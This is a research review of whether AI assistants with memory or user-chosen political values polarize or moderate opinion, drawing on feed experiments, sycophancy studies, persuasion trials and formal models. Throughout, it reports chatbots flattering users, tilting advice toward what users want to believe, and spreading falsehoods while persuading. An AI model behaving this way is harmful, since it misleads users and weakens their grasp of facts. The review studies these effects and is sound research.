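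The feed experiments can replace the invented value of b in the earlier arithmetic, where b is the share of a lean that passes into users' opinions. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content by 0.77 SD, and seven of their eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 SD, which puts b at about 0.04 or less. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on increased the share of conservative posts by 0.35 SD and moved opinions by 0.12 SD, which puts b at about a third. This second figure is less certain because only a small group of participants let the researchers record their feeds. The earlier guess of a tenth lies between the two. Applying either figure to AI assistants assumes that one SD of slant in a feed is as persuasive as one SD in an assistant's answers, which nobody has tested.

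As in the feed experiments, if a company turns off an AI's memory for some long-standing users and their opinions stay the same, it can't conclude that memory never influenced them. It also needs to compare new users who start with memory on to those who start with it off.

Several differences between feeds and assistants suggest that b should be higher for assistants:

- **Assistants write the answer.** An assistant can change the facts it includes, as Grok did with some climate skeptics. A feed can't do that to other people's posts, and the reader can usually see who wrote them.
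- **They reply to objections.** Someone who doubts a post can scroll past it. Someone who doubts an assistant can say why and get an answer to that exact doubt, an advantage that experiments with chatbots can test.
- **They have the user's attention.** Participants in the hostile-posts experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day, and probably read many of them carelessly. A person who asks an assistant about a tax plan wants to know the answer and may not have formed an opinion yet.
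- **They speak in private.** Other people can challenge a misleading post in public. Nobody else sees a misleading answer unless the user shares it.

Privacy also has the opposite effect, because other people can't applaud a private answer for attacking the other party, and the answer doesn't spread to thousands of followers. On social media, writers learn which posts get attention and write more like them. Assistants don't have a crowd of writers competing for attention, although a company may still train its model to please users.

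Other differences point to a smaller total effect. ChatGPT, at least, leans much less toward the user's side than Facebook feeds did. The median Facebook user saw more than three times as much content from like-minded sources as from opposing ones, whereas in the Princeton audit, memory made only a slight difference between the answers Democrats and Republicans received. Most people also spend less time on politics with an assistant than participants in the hostile-posts experiment did on X, where they averaged 44 minutes a day and about a third of the posts were political.

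Tone may be the most important difference for affective polarization. The clearest effects on feelings came from changing how many hostile posts people saw, and the Princeton audit found that memory barely changed ChatGPT's tone. An assistant that politely emphasizes customs revenue to a Republican gives him little reason to hate Democrats. The estimate should be higher for an assistant whose user has told it to mock the other party.

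The feed results therefore probably overestimate how much ordinary assistants increase dislike between parties. They may well underestimate the effect on factual beliefs, because none of the experiments gave two groups of readers contradictory accounts of the same event.

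## Measuring what tailored conversations do to beliefs

Researchers can use chatbots to give two groups of people opposite accounts of the same issue and then measure what each group believes. In some experiments agreeable chatbots made political views more extreme, but in another they pulled people's decisions closer together.

### How to set up the test

A researcher might ask participants to rate their support for gun control from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to a control group or to an assistant that agrees with them, opposes them or sets out both sides. The control group talks about something unrelated or has no conversation. Everyone answers the same question again immediately afterward and once more some weeks later.

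To tell how each conversation changed people's beliefs, researchers need to compare each group with a control group that had neither conversation. Suppose people with the agreeing assistant end up 5 points further from the middle than people with the opposing one. Agreement may have pushed the first group outward, opposition may have pulled the second group inward, or both.

Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Extremity is a person's distance from the middle of the scale, so someone who moves from 70 to 73, or from 30 to 27, has become 3 points more extreme. Polarization is the gap between opposing groups, such as supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws. If a chatbot moves everyone 3 points toward stricter laws, it changes many opinions but leaves that gap the same.

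### Assistants that agree

The best-known experiments are about quarrels rather than politics. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models' replies endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people's did. For posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models' replies supported the writer 51 percent of the time.

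The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot backed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot criticized them, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined disputes produced larger differences. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after an agreeing reply, compared with 75 percent after a critical one.

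Making the tone warmer or telling people that a human wrote the reply did not change these effects on judgment. Participants trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

There was no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show the difference between the effects of approval and disapproval, and some of that difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Its study of 1,099 people compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one and found that a single agreeing conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

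The main evidence on political views comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), one group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their views, another with one told to question them, and a third with one given no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

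Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and made people 4.04 points more certain of them. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

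In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. Attitudes differed between the agreeing and disagreeing groups only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. So a one-sided choice of facts seems to shift opinions more than flattery does.

This makes the Princeton audit somewhat less reassuring, since memory changed ChatGPT's answers mostly through what they emphasized. But the shift was far smaller, at 0.08 points on the audit's seven-point scale. If a chatbot told to agree leans 2 points toward the user on that scale (an invented figure), and the effect on beliefs shrinks in proportion to the lean, memory would make attitudes about 0.1 points more extreme per conversation, instead of 2.68.

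### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Small effects might build up over many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults and gave most of them an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, while a control group had none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where approval could do harm.

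The agreeing chatbot did not make people more certain of their views than the neutral one, and certainty did not rise from one session to the next. It also had no detectable effect on intellectual humility. But people increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, people with the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

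These differences are small, and people did not spend less time with others. But friends and relatives often correct a person's mistaken ideas, so an assistant that partly replaces their advice could weaken one of the influences that keep people's opinions from diverging. A study that measured only political attitudes would miss this. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test political attitudes, so their flat certainty scores do not prove that a partisan assistant has no cumulative effect.

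### When agreeable advice narrows a gap

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the effect on choices. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and some after talking to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

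The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Still, the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 SD smaller among those who talked to it than among those who decided alone. A more sycophantic version weakened this convergence, but its users still did not end up significantly further apart than people who decided alone.

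The result surprised specialists. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 percent had predicted that the conversations would drive choices apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something useful from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. A little probability theory shows why that allowance matters. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person learns from evidence,

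new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose a man gives even odds that tariffs saved jobs in his town, and his assistant finds three facts in favor. If he thinks that each fact is twice as likely to turn up if he is right, his odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. But if he knows that the assistant would have found three such facts either way, the ratio is 1 and he should stay at 50 percent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the danger of not knowing this: a user who takes selected evidence at face value becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

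In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits the idea that users learn to discount flattery. But participants in the political experiments tended to see chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. People may discount praise for their investment plan more readily than support for their politics. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had also first seen most of the 30 decisions only minutes earlier, so they had much more to learn from a chatbot than someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years.

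### Assistants with a position of their own

Persuasion experiments assign the chatbot a side regardless of what the user thinks. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Effects were especially strong among voters who favored the other candidate. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points, according to Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads*.

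About a third of the effect remained when Lin and colleagues asked participants again more than a month later. A shift of four points would shrink to a little over one, which is still notable after a single conversation. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have put them on guard, but they also had to pay attention to an argument that many voters would have stopped reading.

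Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, as Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the arguments:

- They added the user's starting opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's prompt.
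- They trained the model further on conversations that included people's opinions, age, gender, party and other details.
- They used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

Personalization made models only slightly more persuasive, and its gains were small compared with those from larger models and from training for persuasion. A tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of checkable claims per conversation.

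This is reassuring about political campaigns that want to aim a different argument at each voter, but it is weak evidence about the effects of users configuring an AI's values. In these experiments, personalization meant arguing more persuasively for a position the researchers had chosen. A user who configures an assistant's values changes the position itself. Tailoring may add little to persuasion and still matter a great deal if it moves the beliefs of Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

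Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots that supplied the most information also supplied the most misinformation. Vargiu and Nai add that inaccuracies were more common when chatbots argued for right-wing positions, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. If two users' assistants each gather as many points as possible for one side, the users may come away with different errors as well as different emphases.

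Chatbots can persuade people without being instructed to. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss political issues with chatbots that were supposed only to inform them. Voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the same preference as the chatbot. The effect did not detectably vary with how much they knew about AI, followed the news or cared about politics. Default assistants may therefore influence opinion too, so a fair test of configuration has to compare configured assistants with default ones.

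### Assistants that argue back or correct mistakes

The same persuasive power can reduce disagreement. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 American adults. A chatbot identified each person's most polarized view, on an issue such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, and argued against it. Afterward, these participants held less extreme views than those who had chatted about a nonpolitical topic.

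The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. One version was firm and direct, while another argued against the user's view but acknowledged other positions and asked questions. People who talked to the more receptive version felt warmer toward those who disagreed with them and were more willing to talk to those people in future. This fits the results for hostile posts on social media.

Personalized assistants can also bring people closer to the same facts. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) tested 1,265 people around the 2024 US election. Participants rated a factual claim about immigration, inflation, fuel or overpopulation on a five-point scale, then saw three other answers and could change their own. In the control group, all three answers came from humans. In the other group, two came from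 humans and one from a personal bot. The bot had the correct answer and presented the evidence in a style, and from news sources, that it predicted the person would like.

Participants with a bot moved 0.35 points toward the truth, compared with 0.10 points in the control group. (One table in the paper swaps these labels, but the text and the other results match the order given here.) People with a bot could choose whose answers to see next. Seventy percent followed the bot at least once, and when they followed other participants, they tended to choose people with more accurate beliefs.

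The experiment had no bot that gave everyone the same message, so it can't show that personalization caused the improvement. A well-informed source might have helped as much without personalization. The experiment does show that an assistant can adapt its style and sources to each user while giving everyone the same account of the facts.

### Why the results point in different directions

A simple formula accounts for most of this. Let x be a person's opinion from 0 to 100, A the position that the assistant's answers support, and k the share of the distance between them that the person moves. After a conversation, the new opinion is

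x′ = x + k × (A − x).

If supporters of a policy start at 80 and opponents start at 20, the gap between them starts at 60. This example uses an invented k of 0.1.

| What the assistants are set to do | Supporters end at | Opponents end at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push each side to its own extreme (100 and 0) | 82 | 18 | 64 |
| Take each side's part mildly (70 and 30) | 79 | 21 | 58 |
| Give everyone the middle position (50) | 77 | 23 | 54 |
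| Argue for the policy with everyone (100) | 82 | 28 | 54 |
| Argue the opposite extreme to each side (0 and 100) | 72 | 28 | 44 |

The chatbots that Rathje and colleagues told to agree with users belong in the first row, and Hruschka and Appel's belong in the last. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot resembles the mild assistant in the second row because it favored the user's side but gave enough of the other side's case to moderate the user's views. So configuring an assistant can reduce polarization if the assistant is less one-sided than its user.

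A single propagandist (fourth row) narrows the gap as much as a neutral assistant does, but by moving everyone toward its own view. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee a healthy public debate.

The formula may also explain why Lin and colleagues found stronger effects among a candidate's opponents, who had further to move. But it is too simple, because it predicts that opposing someone at 80 would move them four times as far as agreeing with them, whereas Rathje and colleagues found effects of about the same size. People may give less weight to a chatbot they see as biased against them, which would make k smaller when it disagrees.

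### When the user changes the assistant

A can also change during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered one of 50 disputed topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a model. Others debated a chatbot that had taken a position. In one of these debate groups, the chatbot also had personal information about the participants, including their answers to a survey on related issues.

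The people barely changed their minds, while the chatbots shifted much more, toward the user's views. Personal information made both shift more, though the change in people was still small. Both were most likely to shift after the user told a personal story.

In the formula, A drifts toward x, so the assistant's pull weakens. An assistant set to challenge someone may be agreeing with them ten minutes later, which would undo the benefit that Hruschka and Appel found. The user may also take the chatbot's change of position as independent confirmation, when the change only reflects what they told the chatbot. Researchers therefore need to score the whole conversation rather than rely on the assistant's initial instruction.

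### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet published a trial that lets people choose their own assistant's values and tracks their beliefs for months. Nearly all the experiments above randomly assigned people to a chatbot, which shows how that chatbot affects the average participant. In everyday life, though, the people who get a partisan assistant will be those who want one.

The difference can be large. Let s be the share of people who would choose an agreeing assistant. If researchers assign it to everyone, they measure

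average effect = s × (effect on choosers) + (1 − s) × (effect on everyone else).

Suppose s is 10 percent and the experiment finds an average rise in extremity of 2.7 points. Choosers might not move at all, because they already hold extreme views and know all the arguments, while everyone else moves 3 points. Or choosers might move 9 points, because they trust an assistant they picked themselves, while everyone else moves 2. Both cases give an average of 2.7, but offering the setting would not change extremity in the first case and would raise it by 9 points among choosers in the second.

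Existing research doesn't settle which case is closer to reality. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeing one. They mostly said that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments also preferred agreement to disagreement. But when Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and enjoyable, and slightly fewer wanted to use it again. None of these studies let people choose a chatbot's political values, and none measured whether agreement changed beliefs most among the people who chose it.

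In a better trial, researchers would ask all participants which values they would give their assistant, then give a random half their choice. They would randomly assign the others to the default, their own side's assistant or one that presents several views. To measure the effect on people who choose a conservative assistant, researchers could compare those who asked for one and got it with those who asked for one and got the default. People who didn't get their choice might be annoyed or go back to their usual assistant, so researchers would also have to record what participants actually used.

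A company could run a simpler version by showing a values menu to a random half of new users. This would measure the effect of offering the choice, which is the decision the company really faces. To estimate the effect on people who change the setting because of the menu, researchers can divide:

effect on those who change = effect of the offer ÷ extra take-up.

If the menu raises the share of users with a partisan assistant from 5 to 25 percent, and average extremity rises by 0.2 points, the effect on the extra 20 percent of users is 0.2 ÷ 0.20, or 1 point. This calculation assumes that the menu affects beliefs only through the setting. That assumption could fail if seeing "conservative" and "progressive" side by side makes people think of themselves more as partisans.

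Either trial should measure factual beliefs and trust in sources, as well as policy opinions and feelings toward the other party, and should repeat these measurements after the settings have been removed. Participants should also be able to change the setting during the trial. Someone who starts with a mildly conservative assistant may ask for a more conservative one six months later, or get bored with being agreed with and switch the setting off. These changes couldn't be observed if the setting were fixed on the first day.

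## Adding up the effect on a whole population

A trial like the one just described would show how a chosen assistant affects the people who choose it. But a society also includes people who keep the default, and the two groups talk to each other. If the keenest supporters of two parties make up a tenth of users and move further apart while everyone else moves closer together, the average gap between the parties can still shrink. To estimate the effect on a population, researchers need to know who moves in which direction and what happens when those people talk to each other.

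### Why better filters can divide people or mix them

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, studied a version of this problem in the early years of the web. In their model, each person knows something about several topics and has time for only a few contacts. A list of numbers, one per topic, describes what a person knows, and the similarity of two people is

similarity = (P₁ · P₂) ÷ (‖P₁‖ × ‖P₂‖).

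The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Similarity is 1 when two people know the same topics in the same proportions and 0 when they share no topics.

Suppose a baker has spent two hours reading about bread and one about meat, and a butcher has done the reverse. Their lists are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their similarity is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If an online service lets each spend all three hours reading about their own trade, the lists become (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the similarity falls to 0.

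In one of the model's examples, 12 people belong to three types. When they can reach only a mixed group of neighbors, their average similarity is 0.77. When they can reach everyone and prefer their own type, it falls to 0.27. Even a weak preference lowers similarity. With two contacts each, the average is 0.69 if people have no preference, 0.44 if they reserve one contact for their own type, and 0.25 if they reserve both. More time for contacts doesn't mix the groups if people spend it on more people like themselves.

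If people want more variety than their surroundings offer, better filters instead bring the groups together. The effect depends on whether people want more or less variety than they would otherwise get. The version published in 2005, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, concludes that as technology improves, preferences determine the boundaries between communities.

For an assistant, "what they would otherwise get" is usually the default. A user who asks for the best case against her own opinion is configuring the assistant to broaden her view. The popularity of Facts Only in the TailorMadeTimes experiment suggests that many people don't want a narrower view than the default offers. But Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson warned that a filter can strengthen the preference it serves, so that people then want a narrower filter. They also foresaw filtering on people's behalf "with or without their foreknowledge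 and consent", and an assistant's memory fits that description.

The model tracks which topics people know about but not what they believe about them. It would count two people who each spend three hours on tariffs as identical, even if one's assistant contradicted the other's.

### When advice is tilted to please

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model what people believe. In their model, an AI knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's choices. Its objective rewards both accurate advice and making the user feel well off, so the AI tilts its advice toward what the user would like to be true.

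Suppose a tariff has raised prices by either 2 or 4 percent, and the AI knows which. Whichever it was, the AI tells the tariff's supporters that the rise was "modest" and its opponents that it was "steep". Users who take these words at face value will disagree about prices because they disagreed about tariffs. A supporter who knows that the AI plays down bad news for people like her can allow for the slant, but she still can't tell whether the rise was 2 percent or 4.

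Egorov and Sonin derive both results in general form. Naive users mistake the AI's political accommodation for information, so they become polarized and radicalized. Sophisticated users filter out the predictable slant but still learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic. In their model, users who correctly anticipate how sycophantic the AI is can recover all the information, and only unexpected sycophancy does harm. If Egorov and Sonin are right, a country of sophisticated users might avoid polarization but become less well informed, and a survey of the gap between parties would not detect the loss.

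Their model also contradicts the usual picture of an echo chamber. The distortion matters least when a person's beliefs already match their political preferences, and most when the two conflict. A Republican who wants tariffs to work and is sure they do has little to gain from reassurance. One who wants them to work but suspects they have raised prices has more to gain, and may lose a well-founded doubt. If such doubters help a party take the other side's evidence seriously, losing them could do more damage than you would expect from their number.

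How much of this happens depends on how strongly companies' products favor pleasing the user. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones. Most of the messages were about economic decisions, so political questions could show a different trend.

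### The break-even share of users

A simple sum can combine the people who configure an assistant with those who don't. Two political camps start some distance apart. Let t be the share of each camp that configures an assistant to lean its own way (the earlier arithmetic called this p). These users move a distance s away from the other camp. Everyone else moves a distance c toward it, because the default gives both camps the same answers. The gap between the camps then changes by

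2 × [t × s − (1 − t) × c].

The gap holds steady when the two terms in the brackets are equal, which happens at

t = c ÷ (s + c).

If s is 0.05 SD and c is 0.02 SD, the break-even share is 0.02 ÷ 0.07, or about 29 percent.

| Share who configure toward their own side | Outward push per camp | Inward pull per camp | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 SD | 0.0190 SD | 0.033 SD narrower |
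| 25% | 0.0125 SD | 0.0150 SD | 0.005 SD narrower |
| 29% | 0.0143 SD | 0.0143 SD | None |
| 50% | 0.0250 SD | 0.0100 SD | 0.030 SD wider |

Both distances are assumptions, since nobody has measured s or c for a whole population. The break-even share is sensitive to them, and it falls to 9 percent if c is only 0.005 SD. If the default doesn't move people closer together at all, any amount of partisan configuration widens the gap.

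Roughly 2 to 5 percent of users deliberately choose their own side, by the earlier estimate, which is far below the break-even share of 29 percent. Memory could affect many more people, but it seems to move them less. The Princeton audit found a lean of 0.10 SD. If a tenth of that passes into opinions, s is 0.01 SD and the break-even share rises to 67 percent. On these assumptions, neither deliberate choice nor memory would widen the average gap at present.

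In the 25 percent row, the camps move slightly closer together on average, but two configured users from opposite camps end up 0.10 SD further apart. If configured users are also the people who run local parties and vote in primaries, politics could become more polarized while the typical citizen becomes less polarized.

### What happens when people talk to each other

Adding up the effects on individuals assumes that people never discuss what they have learned. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues studied how AI affects opinion when people use it to write to one another. They had AI models from five families draft and improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. According to a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, the models systematically altered the direction of users' messages. The researchers then added this kind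 of bias to a standard model of how opinions spread and ran simulations on data from real social networks. In these simulations, small biases in individual posts could grow into a much larger shift in average opinion.

A simplified version of the standard model shows why. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they hear, with weight w on the latter. If an AI shifts every message by one point in the same direction, average opinion eventually shifts by

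w ÷ (1 − w) points.

With w at 0.8, the effect is 4 points, because people absorb the slanted messages and pass on their new opinions, which the AI slants again. With w at 0.3, the effect is less than half a point. So the bias grows only when people give more weight to others' views than to their own original views.

Assistants that lean toward their own users would slant the two camps' messages in opposite directions. If people hear only from their own camp, the multiplier applies to each camp separately and drives them apart. If half of what everyone hears comes from each camp, the slants cancel out and don't affect the gap between the camps. Contact between the camps therefore protects against this widening, and the filters in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model can preserve that contact or remove it.

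Political parties may also polarize in response to voters. *AI and Social Media*, by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, presents a model in which recommendations and targeted advertising on online platforms polarize voters, and the parties then polarize too. The model doesn't cover assistants, but parties could react the same way to voters polarized by assistants. A change of a few hundredths of an SD among voters might then have a larger effect on the choices they get at an election.

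### The argument that assistants bring people together

The sum assumes that the default pulls people toward each other. Matthews makes the fullest case for this in *Pro-social media*, which divides media into those that spread people's views of reality apart and those that draw them together. The printing press spread views apart by letting readers compare contradictory texts and helping Protestants spread their ideas. American network television drew views together. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three newscasts with similar outlooks.

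Matthews thinks language models resemble network television, because companies train them on very similar text and they give most people much the same answers. He gives the example of Renee Good, a driver whom an immigration agent shot and killed in Minneapolis. People on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok, though made by Elon Musk's company, answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives on X. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

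The philosopher Dan Williams developed the argument in a March 2026 essay. According to the news site Hvylya, he thinks that social media helped populists by showing voters opinions that elites had kept out of view, and that language models shift opinion back toward expert consensus. Matthews quotes his summary: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it."

Later that month the *Financial Times* published Burn-Murdoch's attempt to measure the effect, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used survey data on Americans' political opinions to test how chatbots affect conversations about politics, and found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled them toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the center-left. Hard-liners on both sides became more moderate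 on average even when the chatbot knew their politics.

Burn-Murdoch used language models in place of real users, as James Rosen-Birch pointed out in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated user's final opinion by giving 80 percent of the weight to the starting opinion and 20 percent to the chatbot's answer, so a user at 90 on a 100-point scale who got an answer at 60 would end up at 84. He justified the weights with a large persuasion study, but Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that study were instructed to persuade people, and that its results don't support a general 20 percent shift.

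The weights affect only the size of the result, because any weight above zero on a moderate answer makes a hard-liner more moderate. But the direction depends on assuming that people move toward a chatbot's answers, when they might instead ignore or react against them. So the analysis is useful evidence that chatbots' answers are more moderate than hard-liners' opinions, but it doesn't show how chatbots change those opinions. Rosen-Birch also complains that the analysis ignores sycophancy. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots that had been told the user's politics, although that is different from adapting to the user over months.

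Experiments with real people give mixed support for c. Few of the decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were political, and in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, the chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were. *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (Mihm, 2026) cites another study, in which people who discussed politics with chatbots tended to moderate their views. So c could be small or even zero for political opinions.

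The default also has to be roughly the same for everyone. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test before Sweden's election that year. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the resulting 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. A Swede who chooses Grok for its outlook is therefore no longer using the common default, even if they don't change any settings.

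Matthews acknowledges that models behave in much the same way for everyone only until users give them instructions or context. He thinks very few people do this heavily, and his example of someone who does is a programmer who runs 20 coding agents with customized files. This example leaves out memory, which supplies context automatically, although it had little effect in the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy. It also leaves out long political conversations like those in *AI Pandering*. Matthews says sycophancy is his biggest reservation.

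### The danger of too much agreement

If assistants do bring people together, those people may all end up making the same mistakes. Mihm compares chatbots to Walter Cronkite, the trusted anchor of *CBS Evening News*, and warns that they have a built-in bias toward conventional wisdom. Such a bias can exclude views that later become acceptable, as it did on network television. In 1961, according to Matthews, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could have expressed the same opinion on air without trouble.

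Agreement can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. Suppose 11 people judge a claim independently, and each is right 70 percent of the time. A majority vote is right about 92 percent of the time, because their errors tend to cancel out. If they all accept the answer of one assistant that is right 80 percent of the time, each person does better than before, but the vote is right only 80 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and people's errors are never fully independent, but the example shows why narrowing the gap between two camps isn't always an improvement.

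Some evidence suggests that AI already pushes people's writing toward neutral positions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly chose 55 who could use a language model as much as they liked. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of essays that took neither side was nearly 70 percent higher. But participants chose how much to use the model, so people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

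A second test in the same paper avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using comments from human experts. The models made larger changes than the students had made in their own revisions, and moved the essays in the same direction, whereas the students' small changes had gone in many directions. This happened even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the technology's "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, a model changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

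The range of arguments shrinks too. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3 percent were unique within their debate, compared with only 3.4 percent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. The human writers also discussed religious ritual, advertising and cultural differences. The models took a strong position in 63.4 percent of their essays, compared with 76.1 percent for the human writers. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the newspaper had invited the human writers and presumably wanted a variety of views.

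Kim and colleagues' results only partly support Gârbacea's argument that configuration is the remedy. When they asked the models for diverse answers, each model still produced only about half of the main arguments that people had made. When they gave the models a particular writer's main argument, background and tone, the models' supporting reasons were still more repetitive than those of human writers. So if millions of people set their assistants to "conservative" or "progressive", the country could end up with two stock sets of arguments, and be more divided and less varied than before.

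### Online political talk after ChatGPT's launch

One study has looked for effects on public debate as a whole. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analyzed nearly 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They measured how the comments changed after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, and subtracted the change over the same dates a year earlier to remove ordinary seasonal patterns.

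The researchers scored each comment's political slant by its use of phrases that Democrats and Republicans in Congress favor, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". After the launch, commenters who had leaned liberal posted more liberal comments, and those who had leaned conservative posted more conservative ones. Each group moved by only 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1, but scores cluster so tightly that this was enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Meanwhile, comments became less hostile and less toxic, with toxicity falling by enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile.

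The ideological shift was strongest among people who rarely posted. Their comments also had the largest increases in length and predictability, suggesting AI help. Replies that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the political stance of the post they answered. This reinforced opinions when people replied to their own side and softened them when they replied to the other side, but the reinforcing effect was larger. Civility improved more widely, even in comments that appeared to be written without AI, perhaps because people adjusted to a politer forum.

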